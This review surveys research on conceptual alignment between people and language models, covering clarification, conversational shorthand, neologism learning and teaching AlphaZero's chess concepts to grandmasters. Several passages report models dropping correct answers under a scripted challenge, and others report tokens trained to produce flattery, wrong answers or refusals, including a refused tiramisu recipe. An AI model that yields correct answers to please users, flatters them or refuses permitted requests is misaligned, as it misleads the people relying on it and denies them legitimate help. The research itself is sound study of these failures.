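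Models can have a narrow range of tones and still use a varied vocabulary. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional* (2026), models playing medical patients used more varied words than people in the same role. They often talked too much, though. Claude Haiku 4.5 averaged 36 words a turn, while people averaged 13. *Comparing human and LLM politeness strategies in free production* (2025) found that both people and models adjusted their wording to the occasion, but models preferred "fabulous" where people wrote "awesome".

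### How speakers correct each other

Differences like these matter less if the speakers can notice and fix them as they talk. *Mechanisms of alignment* (Gandolfi, Pickering and Garrod, 2022) describes how people do this. In one of its transcripts, a speaker mentions having an evening class, and the listener asks, "On Mondays?" The speaker corrects this to Wednesdays, and the listener repeats "Wednesday", so both now have the same day in mind.

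According to their theory, listeners constantly predict what a speaker will say and compare it with what they hear. A mismatch prompts a question or a correction. Both people also track whether they seem to understand each other, and signal it with remarks such as "Mhm" or "Huh?". Speakers therefore don't have to plan a perfect sentence, because the listener will point out what needs fixing. Asking "Who?" is more efficient than asking "Huh?" because it identifies the problem.

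Gandolfi and colleagues argue that conversation matters most for abstract concepts such as freedom, whose meaning people can't settle by looking at an example together. Transcripts can't confirm what speakers predict, but the paper also cites an experiment in which pairs of people describing positions in a maze came to picture it the same way by repeating each other's wording.

### Shared shorthand

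People who keep talking about the same things develop short names for them. Psychologists call these names conceptual pacts when they are specific to one pair. In *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026) tested whether pairs of GPT-5 agents form such pacts. One agent described an abstract shape, and the other had to find it among 20.

The agents succeeded in 95% of rounds and people in nearly 100%, but only the people became much more efficient. Late in the game, people used about 30% as many content words as at the start, while the agents still used about 90%. A human pair might settle on "the batman", but the agents kept writing full geometric descriptions.

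The researchers also built artificial pairs by combining turns from players who had not played together but were describing the same shape. Among humans, real partners shared far more wording than artificial pairs. For GPT-5, about 98% of turns contained shared wording in both real and artificial pairs, so a shared history made no measurable difference.

That last comparison is weaker than it looks because GPT-5's turns were about eight times as long as people's. Almost any two turns that long would share some words, so a partner's influence would be hard to detect. The agents' failure to shorten what they said is better evidence, although they had no reason to be brief and returned to each shape less often than people did.

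A model can learn to build this shorthand. In *Success and Cost Elicit Convention Formation for Efficient Communication*, Vaduguru, Hua and colleagues (2025) had a model write four descriptions of a picture for another model to identify. They then trained it to prefer the shortest description that worked over longer or unsuccessful ones. When the trained model played with people, its descriptions of photographs became 41% shorter over the game, while success rose by 16%. Training for success alone made messages 7% longer, and training for brevity alone made them harder to understand.

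The training used no new human conversations. By contrast, *Post-training for Efficient Communication via Convention Formation* (2025) improved the same skill with data from natural human conversations. Both results suggest that language models are long-winded because of what developers reward, not because of a fixed limit.

### Asking before answering

Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, studied how often assistants check what a user means. In logs from two chat services, assistants asked for or offered clarification in 2% of their turns, while users did so in 6% of theirs. Users also made almost 16 times as many follow-up requests as assistants did. In one of the logs, 12% of first messages showed signs of a misunderstanding, compared with 30% of messages that came after such a sign.

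In a comparison set where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified 2% of the time, so the figure is not low in itself. But users there corrected or reworded their requests in about 7% of turns, compared with 23% in the chat logs. The requests in the logs were more open-ended, so an assistant probably needed to ask more often.

*Referential ambiguity and clarification requests* (2025) found that people facing an ambiguous phrase usually acted on a guess, while language models sometimes asked for clarification.

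Shaikh and colleagues also built a benchmark, RIFTS, from 1,740 real requests. It tests whether a model asks a question when a request needs one and answers directly when it doesn't. Models from 2024 and early 2025 averaged 23%, below the 33% expected from guessing. They handled clear requests almost perfectly but asked a suitable question only 2% of the time when one was needed.

A small Llama model reached 54% when a second model predicted which requests would cause trouble and prompted it to ask. The researchers had used the same kind of prediction to select the test requests, which probably raised the score. The predictions were only modestly better than chance.

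### Feeling understood

Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) say in *Is That Clear?* that assistants now ask clarifying questions more often, and they tested how this affects users. They gave 180 people everyday decisions, such as buying a smart lock that had to be installed within a week. For half of them, the assistant first asked two questions about preferences. Two of the three answers each person received broke a stated requirement, for example by proposing a lock that would take two weeks to arrive.

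| Measure | No questions | Two questions |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing an answer | 81 seconds | 55 seconds |
| Correct answers accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty answers accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who answered questions felt better understood, and they checked the answers they received less. They became more willing to accept any answer, good or bad, but not clearly worse at telling the two apart, since the gap in acceptance was 22 points without questions and 24 with them. Some of the added willingness was reasonable, because the answers also fitted their preferences better.

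More worryingly, people accepted 60% of faulty answers when the error was in a part of the decision the assistant had asked about, and 43% when it was elsewhere. Someone who had just said they would install the lock themselves seems to have assumed that because the assistant paid attention to that preference, it had also respected the deadline.

### Responding to correction

Users also need a model to respond sensibly when they question its answer. In *Talking to a Know-It-All GPT or a Second-Guesser Claude?*, Lachenmaier, Bultmann and Zarrieß (2026) gave five models about 5,100 mathematical questions, roughly half of them unanswerable. They then either asked "Are you sure?" or suggested a different answer, which was always 36.

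When challenged, GPT-4o kept over 99% of its correct answers to solvable questions, but it also kept about three-quarters of its wrong answers to impossible ones. A DeepSeek model kept only 57% of its correct answers to solvable questions after being asked "Are you sure?", while Claude Sonnet 4.5 kept 98%. Claude corrected its wrong answers to impossible questions 34% to 46% of the time after a neutral challenge, but only 13% of the time after a misleading suggestion.

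In human conversation, "Are you sure?" invites the other person to check. These models often either ignored this or treated it as evidence that they were wrong. The questions were narrow and the follow-ups scripted, so the exact rates may not apply to ordinary conversation.

### Repairing a concept

A correction is harder to make when the person and the AI system understand a concept differently. In *Alignment Games*, Subramonyam, Agrawala and Follmer (2025) give the example of a request to make a poster "more visually appealing for a five-year-old". The system adds bright colours and cartoons, but the requester had imagined bolder shapes and less text. If the requester then asks for a "less childish" poster, the system might change the colours but leave all the text.

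One proposal is for the system to show the user how it has interpreted the request. This interpretation, or conceptual frame, lists the features that matter, the preferred value of each, how the features depend on one another, any fixed limits, and which features take priority. Two people can then see where they differ. They may disagree about whether the amount of text matters, or agree that it matters but want different amounts.

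The framework describes three kinds of correction:

- Changing the information about the situation: "This will be viewed from across a school hallway."
- Changing how the other party thinks about it: "Imagine a five-year-old seeing this."
- Changing the frame itself: "Put readability before novelty."

After each correction, the parties check the result and stop when their remaining differences no longer matter for the task.

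The benefits of this proposal are untested. Subramonyam and colleagues illustrate it by reinterpreting problems that users had reported with three existing systems, but they don't show that different concepts caused those problems or that the corrections would have solved them. The displayed frame may also differ from what determines the model's output. A trial should include deliberately faulty results, because a plausible list of the user's wishes could make users check less, in the same way as clarifying questions.

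Simple forms of this idea are already in use. Watkins, Moss and colleagues (2025), in *What's so Human about Human-AI Collaboration, Anyway?*, describe factory workers who kept leaving objects in front of a camera that was collecting data for an AI assistant. The engineers marked the camera's field of view on the workbench with tape and report that they then collected good data far more often, though they did not run a controlled comparison.

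### Should a machine match people or only understand them?

Speakers distinguish understanding from agreement. Gandolfi and colleagues point out that someone who says "Mhm" during an argument is signalling that they follow it, not that they accept it. An assistant likewise needs to recognise that a customer is angry, but sounding angry too would rarely help. In *Moral Mazes in the Era of LLMs*, people's emails often had the right message but the wrong tone, and a model's more professional rewrite probably helped some of them succeed.

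Matching how people talk matters when the machine stands in for a person. A simulated patient who stays cheerful and talks at length is poor practice for a medical student, and a simulated public debate without irritation will make agreement look too easy. Matching also matters when someone asks for text in their own voice.

For most other uses, a machine can keep its own concepts if it can translate between them and the user's. If wording that GPT-4 treats as "proud" sounds neutral to people, a system could use the shared map to choose stronger wording. Huang and colleagues suggest testing whether such maps predict how well people and machines communicate, which would show whether these differences matter in practice.

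A model can do harm by matching a user without understanding them. For example, if a user asks whether the answer is 36 and the model gives up a correct answer to agree, it has treated a question as a correction. It would be better to recheck the problem and explain why the answer isn't 36.

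## New words for concepts that only one side has

Matching concepts across systems works only when both sides have them. *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence* (Hu, 2025) points out that an English speaker and a Chinese speaker can agree on "horse" with a one-line dictionary entry, because both know horses. Someone from a culture without horses would need a long description of the animal and how it differs from others. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim, 2025) argues that people and AI systems often lack each other's concepts in this way, and that researchers should coin new words (neologisms) for the missing ones.

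### The case for coining words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim assume that people and machines divide up the world differently. Their example of a concept that only a machine may have comes from a 2016 match between the Go program AlphaGo and the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaGo's 37th move in the second game astonished experts, and the program went on to win. Some general pattern on the board presumably prompted the move, but nobody has yet identified it.

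Research on chess programs partly supports the premise that some concepts belong to only one side. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* found many human chess concepts inside AlphaZero, a program that learned by playing against itself, without any human games. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied another program of grandmaster strength. They could detect concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy in its early layers, but only 50% to 65% in the deeper layers that drive its best play.

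Familiar words can hide differences between human and machine concepts. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI found a single unit in a network that tracked whether a text was positive or negative, and named it the "sentiment neuron". The name suggests that the unit responds to what people mean by sentiment, but it may differ in ways nobody has checked. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim would give it a new label as a reminder of that possibility. *KoAGE* (2026), which tested language models on newly coined Korean words, found a similar problem in machines. When asked how a word had been formed, models kept their earlier analysis of a familiar word even if the prompt included the correct definition.

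A word also saves people from describing a concept every time they mention it, and it can be combined with other words, as "house" is in "houseboat" and "courthouse". Words that stay in use tend to have a useful level of detail. Nobody needs a word for the exact position of the chairs around one table, and "thing" is too broad to convey much. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim think explanations of AI should aim for the same middle level, between listing every calculation in a network and recording only its answers.

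Some researchers expect the need for new words to grow, because systems that outperform people will have more concepts that people lack. Better models might instead converge on human concepts, but the evidence for this so far is more about broad categories than fine distinctions.

### How a model learns a new word

A language model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has an embedding (a list of numbers) for each one. Teaching it a new word takes three steps:

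1. Add one token to the vocabulary and give it the embedding of some neutral word.
2. Write prompts that use it, such as "How do I get promoted? Give me a ~short answer", and pair each with one response that shows the concept and one that doesn't.
3. Adjust the new embedding until the model favours the first kind of response, and leave every other number in the model unchanged.

The model therefore behaves exactly as before whenever nobody uses the word. In the version that Park, Ramamurthi and Terry (2025), in *Neologism Learning as a Parameter-Efficient Alternative to Fine-Tuning for Model Steering*, tested, the training minimises

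loss = −log σ(β(g⁺ − g⁻)) − log σ(βg⁺), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

Here g⁺ is how much the log-probability of the good response has risen since training began, g⁻ is the same for the bad response, and β is 0.2. At the start, g⁺ and g⁻ are both 0 and the loss is 1.39. If the good response gains 10 and the bad one loses 5, the loss falls to 0.18. The second term stops the training from succeeding merely by making the bad response less likely relative to the good one. In Mistral 7B, this procedure changes 4,096 numbers, while the light form of fine-tuning that Park and colleagues compared it with changes 3.4 million.

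### From human concepts to machine words

Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim trained three new words for Google's Gemma model as a demonstration. One replaced "ensure" in requests for responses of a given length. Gemma never met the requested length on the test questions when the request used "ensure", but met it much more often with the new word.

Another word stood for variety. When the researchers asked Gemma to guess a number from 1 to 9, it nearly always gave 5 or 7. Even 100 of its guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a randomly chosen number, whereas ten random guesses would have a 69% chance. The new word made Gemma's guesses much more varied.

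The third word was meant to teach people one of the machine's concepts. Gemma scored its own responses, and the researchers trained the word on those it rated highest and lowest. When asked for a response that was "extremely" good in this sense, Gemma wrote text that it scored at 3.8 out of 5 on average. The average was 3.2 when it was asked for "extremely not", and in that case it refused a request for a tiramisu recipe. The result taught people something modest about Gemma, which is that it scores effusive language high and refusals low.

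In *Neologism Learning for Controllability and Self-Verbalization*, Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues (2025) tested the method more thoroughly on a small version of Gemma 3. They trained seven words on 700 questions each and tested them on 100 others. The table shows how far each word moved the model from its usual behaviour towards the training examples. For instance, Gemma's answers usually averaged 787 words and the "short" examples averaged 90, so answers of about 439 words would score 50%. A score above 100% means the model went further than the examples.

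| Concept | New word | Model's long description | Best one-word synonym |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long answers | 36% | 39% | 24% |
| Short answers | 105% | 110% | 58% |
| Single sentence | 98% | 98% | 86% |
| Frequent use of "like" | 103% | 32% | 5% |
| Flattery | 103% | 100% | 33% |
| Refusal | 95% | 76% | 44% |
| Wrong answers | 103% | 127% | 24% |
| Average | 92% | 83% | 39% |

### Asking the model what the word means

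The last two columns come from asking the model to explain its new words, although its training had included no definitions. It described answers of the "wrong" kind as showing "a complete lack of understanding of the prompt". To check such explanations, the researchers replaced the new word in a prompt with its explanation and measured whether the effect was the same.

Some of the synonyms were odd, such as "lack", which Gemma produced for the single-sentence word. Asking for "a lack answer" cut Gemma's average response from 42.9 sentences to 15.8, and the median response of a different model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 37 sentences to 4. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues call "lack" a machine-only synonym, because the models treat it as a request for brevity and people don't.

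These results are weaker evidence of self-knowledge than they first appear. Gemini wrote the long descriptions after reading Gemma's answers to twelve questions that contained the new word. Those answers would have displayed the behaviour as well as described it, so Gemini could have described the behaviour from these examples without relying on Gemma's explanations. The researchers suspect this happened with the word for frequent use of "like". A useful control would be to have Gemini write descriptions from Gemma's ordinary answers to prompts that contain the new word but don't ask for an explanation.

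The synonyms may partly reflect the neutral words that the embeddings started from. The word for short answers started as "accurate", and its synonyms included "exact", "precise" and "accurate". The word for using "like" started as "single", and its synonyms were "solitary", "lone", "isolated" and "single". Strange requests in general, not only those using "lack", may shorten answers. Asking for "a text answer" closed 60% of the gap to a single sentence, though asking for "a record answer" closed none of it. Testing a list of unrelated nouns would show how unusual "lack" is.

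### From AlphaZero to grandmasters

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) describe the best attempt to transfer concepts from a machine to people. They looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people lack, then, without using any new words, tried to teach them to four grandmasters, all current or former world champions.

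They treated a concept as a direction v in the network's representation space. AlphaZero plans by exploring many possible continuations, so the researchers compared the continuation it preferred with worse ones. They searched for the v that minimises

‖v‖₁ subject to v · z⁺ₜ ≥ v · z⁻ₜ at every step t.

Here z⁺ₜ and z⁻ₜ are the network's activations along the better and worse continuations, and minimising ‖v‖₁ keeps most entries of v at zero. An all-zero v satisfies the condition as printed, so a working program must also require a minimum gap. If a position after the better move has activations (2, 5, 1) and one after the worse move has (2, 1, 3), then the dot product with v = (0, 1, 0) is 5 for the first and 1 for the second.

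Most of the directions found this way were useless or already familiar, so the researchers applied two filters:

- **Teachability.** They took an earlier version of AlphaZero that rarely chose the right move in positions illustrating the concept, trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.
- **Novelty.** They tried to rebuild v from the main directions in AlphaZero's own games and from those in grandmasters' games. They kept v only if AlphaZero's games always gave the smaller error. This removed 27.1% of the rest.

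About 17 of every 1,000 candidates would pass both filters. The novelty filter shows that a pattern is poorly represented in human games as AlphaZero encodes them, but people may still know the pattern. A grandmaster might understand an idea but seldom get the chance to play it.

Each grandmaster then worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles for each. They first solved the puzzles unaided, then studied AlphaZero's solutions, and finally solved new puzzles on the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

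| Grandmaster | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster moved a bishop straight to a natural square. AlphaZero first moved it further forward, so that Black would push a pawn to drive it back to that same square. The pawn move weakened Black's king, which later allowed White to sacrifice the queen for a lasting advantage. Without the pawn move, the sacrifice would lose. The grandmaster solved none of four puzzles before studying this concept and two of four afterwards.

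All four players improved, but the statistical evidence is weaker than the paper suggests. Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles. The reported standard error of 0.12 is too small, because whole-number changes with that pattern and average would give a standard error of at least about 0.3. The gain could still be statistically significant, but if rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur about 11% of the time.

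A more serious problem is that Schut and colleagues describe no control group for the grandmasters. They did have one for the AI students, which learned a concept faster from positions that illustrated it than from random positions in AlphaZero's games. The researchers acknowledge that the grandmasters may have improved because the solutions encouraged them to look for strange moves in general. Giving some players solutions to unrelated AlphaZero positions would test this.

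The players also may not have learned the same concept as AlphaZero. They never saw a name or description for it, and Schut and colleagues say it isn't immediately clear what the concept's puzzles have in common. The researchers chose puzzles partly to avoid the problem of language, and they suggest that a truly new concept may need a new term.

### A name or a trigger?

A trained token might make a model write briefly without working as a word for brevity. A real word should keep its meaning when people rephrase the request around it, negate it or combine it with other words. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues tested this with five of their words, after training them on either one phrasing or sixteen. The table gives average success on the same scale as before.

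| How the prompt used the words | One training phrasing | Sixteen training phrasings |
|---|---|---|
| Original phrasing | 101% | 94% |
| One word, several phrasings | 75% | 96% |
| One word, negated | 76% | 89% |
| Two words together | 52% | 76% |
| Two words, one negated | 80% | 76% |

Tokens trained with one phrasing behaved partly like buttons. More varied training made them more like words, but that training also included negated examples and took about ten times as many steps. Park and colleagues also had trouble combining new words. Their word for child-friendly answers, "~kidmode", scored 69.2% by itself and 23.4% when a prompt also used their word for short answers.

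*Compositional Steering of Large Language Models with Steering Tokens* (2026) trained a separate token to mean "and" when combining behaviour tokens. On combinations of three behaviours not seen in training, this token achieved 59.6% accuracy, compared with 47.1% for the ordinary word "and" and 33.2% for simply listing the behaviour tokens. So new tokens don't automatically follow the grammar of the language around them, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim expected to be one of their main advantages.

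Someone who knows the word "terse" can also use it in a sentence and recognise terse writing by others. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues prevented their model from producing the new words, so their experiments provide little evidence about whether it could use them. Park and colleagues allowed it, and their model sometimes produced made-up words such as "mutexpoitary" and "poornessily". They suspect that these were failed attempts to write "~kidmode". Asking a model which of two texts is more "~kidmode" would be a simple test of recognition.

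### Is ordinary language enough?

The main objection to coining words is that a longer description can express the same concept. Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim accept that such a description may exist for any concept, but consider it too cumbersome for regular use. Whether they are right depends partly on how often people need the concept. If a description takes 40 words and teaching a new word takes 400 words of examples, the new word saves words overall from the eleventh use onwards. This saving matters more to people than to a machine, which can read the same 40 words in every prompt with little extra computation.

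In most of the experiments, plain English already worked. Hewitt, Tafjord and colleagues produced the examples for their seven concepts by giving a model instructions such as "Be as concise as possible", so each concept already had an English description. On five more complex concepts, such as references to islands, prompts with the description averaged 1.82 out of 2 and prompts with the new words averaged 1.79. Park and colleagues found that their original written instruction did about as well as the new word for short answers (94.8% against 95.5%) and better for child-friendly ones (85.7% against 69.2%).

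Capable models can also learn a word from examples in the prompt, without training. Given ten examples of each of five concepts, Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 96%, while the small Gemma model scored 46%. Gemini's score weakens the case for trained embeddings, but not necessarily for new words, because the prompt gave each concept an invented name.

The best evidence for trained words comes from a concept with no obvious description, which is answers that a stronger Gemini model rates as more probable. A trained word for this concept succeeded 67% of the time, compared with 28% for five examples in the prompt. When the request was only for a short answer, the examples succeeded 92% of the time and the trained word 74%. Both results come from the small Gemma model, which learns poorly from examples, so the trained word's advantage on the first concept might be smaller with a stronger model.

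New words can work better when combined with ordinary language. In the study of steering tokens, tokens combined with written instructions scored highest on unseen sets of three behaviours, at 62.9%. Tokens alone beat instructions alone by 5.5 points.

Other researchers are trying to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary language. A common objection is that the translating model may just paraphrase the text the first model is reading. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) tests for this with models trained to hint at different secret words without saying them. Every model gets the same user message, so the message can't reveal the secret word. A faithful translation would still have to express any machine-only concept in human terms, which Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim warn can mislead.

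A good explanation may matter more to people than a new name. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) describes a 2018 experiment by Stephen Muggleton and colleagues in which participants couldn't reliably work out a concept from examples, but could apply a definition that a program had learned. The grandmasters had only examples, but they are among the best in the world at finding patterns in them. Less expert learners would probably need a definition as well.

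None of these studies tested how many machine concepts a person can remember and use. The grandmasters studied only three or four each, didn't have to learn names for them, and weren't tested later on what they remembered. People learn thousands of ordinary words, but they hear those words repeatedly and use them with others. A specialist might learn a few dozen terms for an AI system's concepts, as doctors and chess players do in their own fields, but a separate word for every pattern in a large network would be too many to use.

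It is therefore important to choose which concepts to name. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) proposes coining a term when existing concepts leave an important distinction unresolved. Models could help coin the words. *KoAGE* simulated the communities in which Korean neologisms arose and found that new words formed in 65% to 100% of cases with leading models from 2025 and 2026, but never with GPT-3.5 Turbo. A single model rarely produced the same word as people, but it formed its word the same way 82% of the time. Words built in familiar ways should be easier to remember than "mutexpoitary", but people would still need to learn the concepts behind them.
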